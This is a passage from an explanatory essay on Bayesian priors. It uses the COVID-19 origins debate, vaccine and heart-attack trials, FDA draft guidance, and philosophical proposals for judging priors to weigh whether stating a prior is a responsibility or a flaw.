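In the vaccine trial, people with different priors would have converged as cases accumulated because they agreed on the likelihood. In the origins debate, people disagreed about how much each new fact should count, and sometimes about which side it favoured, so more evidence could leave them as far apart as before. The argument over the market continued in August 2026, when Weissman (2026) revised a draft paper disputing the leading analysis of where the early patients lived.

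This doesn't show that explicit numbers made matters worse, since people who argue without them might be just as far apart and not notice. Alexander suggested that Rootclaim test its method by training five people in it, having them analyse the same question separately, and seeing whether they get similar answers. Rootclaim doubted that this would convince many people, but said it had no better idea.

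### Choosing what to count for the prior

To estimate how often something happens, we have to decide which past cases it resembles. Philosophers call this group the reference class, and there is often more than one reasonable choice.

Wilf and Miller assumed a natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years, while Stansifer counted only serious ones and assumed one every 160 years. Wilf estimated Wuhan's share of these pandemics at 1.5% by comparing its population with that of urban East Asia. Miller compared it with southern China's and got 3%, but said the share could be as high as 10% because Wuhan was a centre of the wildlife trade. Van Treuren used 1%. The annual chance of a leak would be 0.2% based on the record of high-security laboratories in the United States, but Wilf used 15% because he thought the Institute was careless.

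The figures that people in the debate used or cited put the starting odds anywhere within a 6,000-fold range. The figures least favourable to a laboratory leak make a natural pandemic in Wuhan 2.5 times as likely as a leak, while the most favourable make a leak 2,400 times as likely as a natural pandemic.

Rootclaim's own starting odds also changed. With the location in Wuhan included, they were about 6 to 1 against an engineered virus in its 2020 analysis and 16 to 1 in favour using Wilf's inputs in the debate. The grant proposal became public in between, which may explain part of the change.

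### Dependent evidence and small exaggerations

We can multiply Bayes factors for separate pieces of evidence only if each factor takes the earlier ones into account. The probability of two facts together is:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B | A)

Suppose 1 in 10 engineers would choose an unusual furin cleavage site and 1 in 20 would add an unusual extra building block next to it. If the two choices are independent, the probability of both is 1 in 200. But an engineer who makes one odd choice may have a reason to make another, such as wanting the virus to look natural. If half of those who made the first choice would also make the second, the probability of both is 1 in 20, and assuming independence exaggerates the evidence against engineering tenfold.

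The same problem can exaggerate the evidence for a laboratory escape. In 2020 Rootclaim doubled the odds of an escape because the Institute seemed to be distancing itself from the virus, then raised them by half because the Chinese government was secretive. If a habit of secrecy explains both, the second fact adds little to the first. When a reader asked about dependent evidence, Rootclaim answered that it sorts related information into groups. This helps when connected facts are in the same group, but these two were not.

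Even when the evidence is independent, small exaggerations build up. Suppose five pieces of evidence each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1, and the prior odds are 30 to 1 against it. The table shows what happens if an analyst overstates every factor.

| Factor used for each piece of evidence | All five multiplied | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 32 | 52% |
| 3 | 243 | 89% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 97% |

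Few people could say with confidence whether a piece of evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3, but across several pieces that difference can determine whether an analyst ends up undecided or nearly 90% sure. With 20 independent pieces of evidence, overstating each ratio by 50% would overstate the combined ratio by a factor of more than 3,000.

If the errors were random, many would cancel. If each of five factors were equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, their product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 7.6 if all five were too high. But someone who favours one answer will probably make more errors in that direction.

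### Extreme factors that leave no room for error

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is only as good as the model behind it. Suppose Miller's argument about the market has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and that in this case the chance of an escaped virus first appearing there is also 5%. The overall probability is then:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0026

This is about 1 in 385, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. As in Jaynes's telepathy example, once the evidence looks overwhelming, the chance of a mistake matters more than the calculated probability.

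Weissman compares the market evidence with a DNA match in a criminal trial. The chance of a coincidental match might be one in a billion, but the police could have planted the sample or the crime laboratory could have mixed it up. He lists several conditions that must hold for the market evidence to be as strong as Alexander thought. For example, the search for patients must not have favoured people who lived near the market, and the reports of earlier cases must all be wrong. He argues that the market factor, which Alexander put at 2,200, can't exceed the odds that all these conditions hold. Without that factor, the same calculation gives 130 to 1 in favour of a laboratory origin.

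That limit is too strict, because an error would not necessarily have pointed to the market. In the example above, the model has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, but the factor can still be in the hundreds. But Weissman's general point is right, and it applies to evidence on both sides. He once estimated a 1 in 1,500 chance that a natural virus would have the unusual genetic coding in the furin cleavage site. He raised that to about 1 in 50 after realising that the site probably arrived in a single insertion, which might not resemble the rest of the virus.

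Allowing for error can also go too far. Alexander imagines someone who thinks of 100 absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and gives each a 1% chance. That person would then put the chance of a sunrise at only about 37%.

Treating both sides alike also matters. Wilf said he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but had used a factor of only 20 to allow for mistakes. Comparing this with an unadjusted 1 in 10,000 for the market would unfairly favour a natural origin. The complaint is reasonable, though it assumes that the verdict depended on the calculations, which the judges denied.

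### Choosing the evidence and defining the hypotheses

In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the economist Andrew Levin later reached almost the opposite conclusion from the judges. He multiplied four factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a laboratory origin. The last two factors, which cover the pattern of early cases inside and outside the market, together favour a laboratory by 324 to 1, whereas Alexander's factor for similar evidence favours a natural origin by 2,200 to 1. Weissman agrees with the conclusion but doesn't consider Levin's models especially reliable.

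In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, Gelman (2025) answered "I don't know" when a colleague asked whether Levin's analysis was sound. He thought the likelihood was more of a problem than the prior, because analysts have to decide what counts as data and neither hypothesis is clearly specified.

The first difficulty is that people choose evidence after they know what happened. Someone who checks many features of an outbreak may well find one that looks suspicious by chance, as with the five kinds of pictures in Bem's first experiment. Presenting that feature alone as strong evidence would be misleading. In the comments below Gelman's post, Weissman wrote that he had at first left out an unusual pattern in the virus's genome, partly for this reason. He began to count it when drafts of the 2018 grant proposal turned out to describe a similar pattern. Another commenter objected that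 the same features occur in natural viruses.

The second difficulty is that "a laboratory origin" covers several stories. Researchers might have engineered the virus, or one of them might have caught an unmodified virus from a sample. Suppose that an engineered virus would have a certain feature 20% of the time, while an unmodified or natural one would have it 1% of the time. If we consider the two laboratory stories equally likely, the feature gives a Bayes factor of 10.5 in favour of a laboratory origin. If we assign engineering only 10% of the laboratory hypothesis's probability, the factor falls to 2.9. These shares are priors too, so two people can agree on the starting odds and on how likely the feature is under each story, and still disagree about the Bayes factor.

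## Is stating a prior a responsibility or a flaw?

Writing down probabilities did not bring people together in the debate over the origins of COVID-19, but it did let outsiders see that much of the disagreement was about a seafood market. Many Bayesians think this is reason enough to state a prior. Their argument has three premises:

- Every method of drawing conclusions from data depends on somebody's judgement.
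- Nobody can criticise a judgement that stays hidden.
- Readers can examine a stated prior, replace it with their own and hold its author to it.

If these are true, it is more responsible to state a prior than to use a method that only seems to do without judgement.

### Judgement in methods that have no prior

I. J. Good thought statisticians could rarely avoid subjective judgements of probability, but often hid them in "apparently non-Bayesian procedures in the approved sweeping-under-the-carpet manner" (quoted in a reader's comment on *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*). In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2026) lists some of these judgements, such as which model to build, which quantities to treat as independent, and when the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

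Some other modelling choices matter as much as a prior. Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, give the example of an election modeller who can predict either the margin of victory or just the winner. Predicting just the winner is easier to explain but discards information. If a measurement follows a bell curve, recording only whether each person is above or below the middle loses about 36% of the information about a small difference between two groups. In a trial with 300 patients, that is equivalent to losing about 109 patients.

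A P value also depends on more than the data, as James Berger and Donald Berry argued in a 1988 article on what they called the illusion of objectivity. Suppose 17 people each try two cold remedies, and 13 prefer the new one. If the investigator planned to ask exactly 17 people, the P value is 0.049. If the plan was to keep asking until each remedy had at least 4 supporters, and the 17th person was the old remedy's fourth, the P value is 0.021. The P values differ because each takes into account all results at least as extreme as the one observed, and the plan determines which other results were possible. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior would be 98.5% sure that most people prefer the new remedy under either plan.

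A frequentist can fairly reply that a plan is easier to check than a prior, because the investigator can register the plan in advance and anyone can later see whether the trial followed it. But someone still has to choose the plan, the outcome to measure and the threshold for success. Even Greenland (2019), a prominent critic of Bayesian practice, writes in *Condemning Statistics* that subjective elements "play a decisive role in all statistical analyses".

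### Reporting evidence and leaving out opinion

Even if analysts can't avoid judgement, they might still keep their opinions about the hypothesis out of the results. Bradley Efron argued in 1986 that a concern for objectivity is a major reason why most scientists aren't Bayesians. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. On her view, it doesn't matter how strongly anyone believed the claim beforehand.

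A Bayesian can partly meet this demand by publishing the Bayes factor and letting readers supply their own prior odds. This works for a blood test, but in the precognition dispute the Bayes factors themselves depended on researchers' priors for the size of the effect.

Mayo's approach avoids that difficulty, but Gelman and Hennig point out that somebody has to define the set of repetitions a frequentist probability refers to. Error rates also don't give a doctor or a regulator the probability that a claim is true. The blood test had the same error rates in the screening programme and the clinic, but a positive result meant very different things.

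The statistician Michael Goldstein argued in 2006 that subjective Bayesian analysis is the only feasible method for many important practical problems. If he is right, people working on those problems have to use a prior, but needing one is no reason to trust the one they choose.

When Efron returned to the subject in 2013, he concluded that we shouldn't uncritically accept Bayesian calculations with uninformative priors and should check them with frequentist methods, according to *Comment on "Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century" by Bradley Efron* (2013). The comment argues that every statistical result deserves a critical look, and that Efron's example contained no data and used priors that weren't really uninformative. Bayesian calculations and frequentist checks can be used together. Pfizer's vaccine trial, for example, reported posterior probabilities and also limited the type I error rate.

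### Whether data can correct a prior

Gelman and Hennig discuss another reason people single out the prior for criticism. With enough data we can check the rest of a model, but the prior may remain unsettled however much we collect. A drug trial with unlimited patients would reveal the drug's average effect and whether patients' results follow a bell curve, but not which effects it was reasonable to expect beforehand.

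Defenders of priors answer that analysts can often estimate a prior from past frequencies, and that other parts of an analysis also involve somewhat arbitrary choices. Estimating a prior from past frequencies works well for drugs, because van Zwet and colleagues could derive their priors from a large collection of earlier trials. It doesn't help with the origin of life, because we have no collection of planets in which to count how often life arose.

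Gelman and Hennig also say that data can't falsify a prior in the strict subjectivist sense, because people must fix it before seeing the data and may not adjust it afterwards. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* describes this as a misconception. Other people, at least, can compare two stated priors by how probable each made the observed result.

In the vaccine trial, the flat prior gave every possible split of the 170 cases a probability of 1 in 171. The strong prior, equivalent to 100 evenly divided cases, gave the observed split of 8 to 162 a probability of about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷. The result therefore favours the flat prior by about 4 × 10¹⁵ to 1, and anyone who had stated the strong prior in advance would need to explain why they chose it.

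The GREAT heart-attack trial was much less informative about its priors. Its result favours the enthusiastic prior over the sceptical one by only 2.4 to 1, and over the cardiologist's by 1.5 to 1. Later trials found a benefit much closer to what the cardiologist expected, so the small trial had slightly favoured the worse prior, the enthusiastic one. The choice of prior matters most in a small trial, where the data can hardly test it. Plenty of data can discredit a prior, but by then most moderate priors lead to similar estimates.

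### What readers can do with a stated prior

*Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* argues that readers will expect any honest account of a Bayesian analysis to specify the prior information used, because Bayesian methods openly admit it. When analysts call their method objective, their assumptions can be hard to recognise.

A stated prior also lets readers work out how much the data contributed and combine that with a prior of their own. Suppose a paper reports a 95% probability that a drug works, starting from a stated prior of 50%. The odds rose from 1:1 to 19:1, so the Bayes factor is 19. A reader who would have started at 10% can multiply odds of 1:9 by 19 and get about 2:1, or 68%. The reader couldn't do this without knowing the paper's prior. When the prior and posterior are both normal distributions, subtracting the prior's precision from the posterior's gives the precision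 of the trial alone.

This matters especially when investigators check their results repeatedly and stop as soon as the results look good enough. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, argues that a Bayesian trial needs no adjustment for repeated checks, and that its error rate is acceptable by definition if the reviewer shares the prior used in the analysis. If the reviewer disagrees with that prior, he recommends simulating how often the trial would reach the right decision. Massonnaud and colleagues found that such disagreements affect the risk of error more as the number of checks grows. In the example, the company would put its chance of being wrong at 5%, while the reader would put it at 32%.

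Using a prior worth 26 patients has much the same arithmetic effect as adding 26 invented patients to the study, and one could object to it on those grounds. But fabrication is wrong because it deceives readers, and readers who know about the 26 patients can take them out again. A commenter on *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* also doubted that a cheat would tamper with the prior, since tampering elsewhere would be more effective. That is plausible as long as readers do look at the prior.

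But stating the prior doesn't reveal every other judgement. French claims only that Bayesian methods are more explicit about some of them, and warns that many uncertainties are impossible to express as probabilities. In the origins debate, the tables of numbers didn't show how people had decided which facts to count as evidence. A carefully documented prior could distract readers from choices like these.

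Analysts may also not believe the priors they state. Senn, who doubted that anybody believed Pfizer's prior, argued in 2011 that most people who think they are Bayesians probably are not. If a prior expressed everything someone believed, that person would have to accept whatever posterior followed from it. In practice, an analyst who gets an absurd answer usually changes the prior. *Holes in Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Yao, 2020) lists the incoherence of subjective priors among the theory's defects.

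A Bayesian can respond by treating the prior as an assumption rather than a statement of belief. The posterior is then what follows from that assumption, whether or not the analyst believes it. Gelman dislikes the phrase "prior belief" for a similar reason, since nobody calls the other parts of a statistical model beliefs. Treating the prior as an assumption answers Senn's objection but weakens the third premise. It is harder to hold people to a prior they never claimed to believe, although a regulator can still hold a company to the prior in its protocol.

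### Gelman and Hennig's virtues

Gelman and Hennig think that the words "objective" and "subjective" are mostly a hindrance. Analysts who fear being called subjective may leave out relevant information or hide the choices they made. They write that "the pursuit of objectivity degenerates easily to a pursuit to merely appear objective".

Gelman and Hennig propose replacing objectivity with the more specific virtues of transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also add stability. Unlike the old terms, these virtues aren't opposites, so an analysis can have all of them.

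The virtues make it easier to identify a prior's particular faults, which the label "subjective" would obscure. Pfizer's prior was transparent, because the company published it to six decimal places, but it corresponded poorly to what researchers knew about vaccines. The cardiologist's prior for the GREAT trial took account of real trials, but it was one person's opinion, and Pocock and Spiegelhalter used it after the GREAT results were known, which raises doubts about impartiality.

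However, the list includes no rule for choosing between virtues when they conflict. A prior built from a company's unpublished data might correspond closely to reality but be less transparent than a flat one, so anyone choosing between the two priors has to judge which virtue matters more.

### The dispute over the FDA's draft guidance

These arguments became practical in January 2026, when the FDA's draft guidance set out how companies could use informative priors in drug trials. In March the medical journal JAMA published three comments on it. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned that Bayesian methods can compromise standards of evidence. They feared that trials would lose objectivity by using companies' or investigators' own priors, give up some of the benefits of randomisation, and rely on strong assumptions that sometimes cannot be verified.

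Jack Lee, Frank Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter argued that a Bayesian analysis directly answers the question people care about by giving the probability that a treatment helps.

In the third comment, Gelman and colleagues proposed that the analysis should state the prior clearly and that readers and reviewers should be able to assess its influence on the result. They added that the data model deserves the same scrutiny, and that analysts may need to revise the prior or the data model when the data arrive. Strict subjectivists would not allow the prior to change then, and changing it could also let a company pick a more convenient one. These rules therefore work best if the company reports the original analysis alongside any revision.

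Gelman and colleagues also point out that the FDA already relies on informal judgement. They cite a survey of 912 applications which found that the agency didn't consistently refer to its own earlier reasoning. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company hadn't compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults, then reversed the decision a week later. Gelman and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian model could have used data from other flu vaccine trials to address the missing comparison openly. Someone would still have had to decide which trials were relevant, but outsiders could have seen that choice.

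Gelman agreed with much of what Evans and colleagues wrote, including that researchers who report results with an informative prior should also report results from a non-informative prior or a non-Bayesian method. He rejected the complaint about randomisation, because a Bayesian analysis relies on randomisation to make the new trial's data informative. He is right when the prior describes the treatment's benefit and comes from earlier randomised comparisons. The complaint is stronger when a company borrows each group's success rate separately from an old trial, as Rebyota's developer did, because nobody randomised patients between the old trial and the new one.

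A reader of Gelman's article thought the problem was a conflict of interest rather than subjectivity, and asked why a regulator would let a drug company choose its own prior. Gelman replied that companies already choose the data model and the effect size they use to plan a trial, and that letting them choose the prior is also acceptable if they have to justify it. Another reader preferred that third parties design and run the trials.

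Gelman's comparison is fair, but the company still has a conflict of interest because it has more to gain from an optimistic prior than from a realistic one. Stating the prior shows the regulator what the company would like to assume, which protects against that conflict only if the regulator is willing to reject the prior.

Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* reports that Sander Greenland doubts this will happen. He used to teach Bayesian methods, including at the FDA, but has become more critical of how people use them. He has reviewed studies that described a prior as "weakly informative" when it pushed the results strongly towards a particular answer. The term has no standard definition, and he thinks the FDA has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines. An FDA spokesperson answered that the agency's review is the main safeguard. John Scott, a senior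 FDA official, acknowledged that two scientists in the same field, or different divisions of the agency, might reasonably disagree about how to handle prior information.

Whether a prior is weak depends on how much information the data contain. Suppose an analyst uses a bell curve centred on no effect, with 95% of its probability between odds ratios of 0.38 and 2.7. By Spiegelhalter's measure, this prior carries as much information as about 16 deaths. GREAT, which was worth about 30 deaths, would have nearly twice the prior's weight. In a trial worth 8 deaths, the prior would have twice the weight of the data, so calling it "weakly informative" would be misleading.

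A public comment, also below Undark's article, proposes a simple remedy: print the prior, the information in the trial and the posterior side by side. The table does this for GREAT. Each row gives the odds ratio at one percentile so, for example, the prior gives a 10% probability to odds ratios below 0.66.

| Percentile | Cardiologist's prior | Trial alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5th | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
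| 10th | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 50th | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 90th | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 97.5th | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Anyone can see that the combined figures are much closer to the prior than to the trial, without having to understand effective sample sizes.

Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, asks analysts not only to be open about their priors but also to base informative ones on published research rather than a single expert's opinion. The amount of information in the prior should also be realistic given the background data. To check this, Oke suggests translating the prior into equivalent data and examining the source of those data as critically as the source of the study's data. For GREAT, this means asking which patients could account for a prior equivalent to observing 237 deaths. A cardiologist who knew of three trials might have a good answer,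 but Oke would want to see the trials.

Oke also recommends a reference analysis that leaves out informative priors, and thinks Bayesian analyses should supplement conventional ones, not replace them. A reference analysis shows how much the prior changed the result, but it isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Gelman and Yao warn that flat or weak priors can lead to terrible inferences, and GREAT's own estimate was probably too high.

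### When is a stated prior a good one?

Someone can state a ridiculous prior openly. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, imagines a man, Ira, who is certain that the moon is made of green cheese. His probabilities are coherent, and no evidence logically consistent with a cheese moon can change his mind.

Subjective Bayesians require only coherence, so they have to call Ira rational. If Ira and an astronomer both publish their priors, a subjectivist can show exactly where they differ but can't say Ira has made a mistake. This seems too permissive, though it is less worrying when the disagreement is milder, as it was among the people who analysed the GREAT trial.

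Objective Bayesians add rules. Regularity allows a probability of 1 only for necessary truths, and the Principal Principle requires people to match their beliefs to their best estimates of objective chances. Beddor finds these rules too weak, because a slightly more cautious Ira could satisfy regularity by being 99% sure that the moon is cheese.

Beddor thinks the principle of indifference has the opposite fault. Besides depending on how we divide up the possibilities, it can prevent us from learning. Suppose we are about to look at three emeralds, each either green or not, and we give the eight possible sequences of colours equal probability. After we see two green emeralds, the probability that the third is green is still 50%, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely. If we had instead treated every proportion of green emeralds as equally likely, as Laplace would have, the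 probability would be 75%.

If objectivists could agree on a rule that picked out a single prior, two people who stated different priors would know that at least one of them was wrong. Weaker rules would often permit both priors. Either way, objectivists also need to explain why their rules are the right ones, and Beddor thinks they have struggled to do so.

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes judging priors partly by the posteriors they produce. Bayes' theorem links the two, so a rule about acceptable posteriors also rules out some priors. One such rule is open-mindedness, which the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 and Belot later adapted. Roughly, any hypothesis that someone takes seriously should be able to become more probable than not. Lin also wants posteriors to converge to the truth as evidence accumulates, and treats this as a basic requirement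 rather than a consequence of other rules.

Lin's example is the question of whether all ravens are black. A flat prior on the proportion of black ravens gives zero probability to a proportion of exactly 100%, so observing any number of black ravens could not make "all ravens are black" probable. Open-mindedness therefore rules out the flat prior for this question, even though it looks neutral.

Suppose one person gives "all ravens are black" a 1% probability and another gives it one in a million, and both spread the rest evenly over the other possible proportions of black ravens. If every raven observed is black, the odds that all ravens are black rise in proportion to the number observed plus one. The first person will think the hypothesis more probable than not after 99 ravens, and the second after about a million. Both priors are open-minded, and both lead to the truth in the end. But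 after 1,000 black ravens, the first person is 91% sure and the second gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1%. Lin's rules exclude closed-minded priors, but they don't determine which of these two people is more reasonable at that point.

Beddor's own proposal borrows from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Because a probability is not simply true or false, Beddor scores its accuracy instead. One way to do this is the Brier score:

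accuracy = 1 − (truth − probability)²

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A prior is justified only if its average score across similar situations is high enough. Beddor suggests setting the standard at the best score the person can achieve.

Beddor applies the rule to the probabilities someone would have before seeing any evidence, but it also works for ordinary priors. Suppose 10% of new treatments are effective. Someone who gives every new treatment a 10% chance of being effective scores 0.91 on average, while someone who gives each a 50% chance scores 0.75. The highest-scoring prior for a claim is the fraction of similar situations in which it is true. Ira would score very badly, because the moon isn't made of cheese in any situation like ours.

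On this view, if two people state different priors, one may be better justified even though both are coherent and equally open. They may not be able to tell which, because reliability depends on what the world is like and not just on how carefully they have reasoned. Reliabilists also have to say which situations count as similar, a problem like the choice of reference class that divided people in the origins debate. For new drugs, we can consult records of past trials, so Beddor's standard could favour something like the evidence-based priors that Oke wants. For the origin of life, the standard may be correct but of no use to us.

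### Reporting results under several priors

No method for choosing the right prior is generally accepted, so many statisticians recommend reporting results under several. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) argues that if a conclusion holds under priors ranging from sceptical to enthusiastic, it comes from the data, not the prior. In its reanalysis of the ART trial, the probability that the treatment was harmful was above 93% under each of three priors, including one that assumed a benefit.

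This is often enough for a decision. In GREAT, even the sceptical prior led to a 94% probability of a benefit. A health service that required a 90% probability could have acted without deciding whose prior was right. One that required 97.5%, as the FDA did for Rebyota, would have had to decide whether to use the sceptical prior.

It could try to avoid the choice by combining the priors, and Penn's software includes tools for pooling experts' opinions. But someone still has to decide how much weight each expert gets. If the cardiologist and the sceptic start with equal weight, the combined probability that home treatment helped is 97.3%, which just misses the 97.5% threshold. If the cardiologist starts with 60% of the weight, the probability is 97.8%, which passes.

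Somebody also has to choose the range of priors. A company could report three priors that all favour its drug, while a critic could always find one sceptical enough to overturn the result. It helps if the analyst sets the range in advance and explains why someone might hold each prior. Readers can then argue about whether the range is wide enough, but to do that they need a view on which priors are reasonable, and the philosophers disagree about that.

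When different priors give different results, that is useful information. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, note that different priors often lead to different conclusions in frontier research, and they use gravitational-wave research to examine when this is a problem. A commenter on Gelman's article argued that if a trial's result changes a lot with the prior, the study doesn't contain enough data to measure the effect well. Reporting a single answer would hide this.

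Trying several priors can't reveal a mistake that all the analyses share. If the investigators in GREAT had miscounted the deaths, the analyses with all four priors would have used the same wrong count. Trying several priors would also have done little to resolve the origins debate, where people disagreed mainly about the likelihoods.
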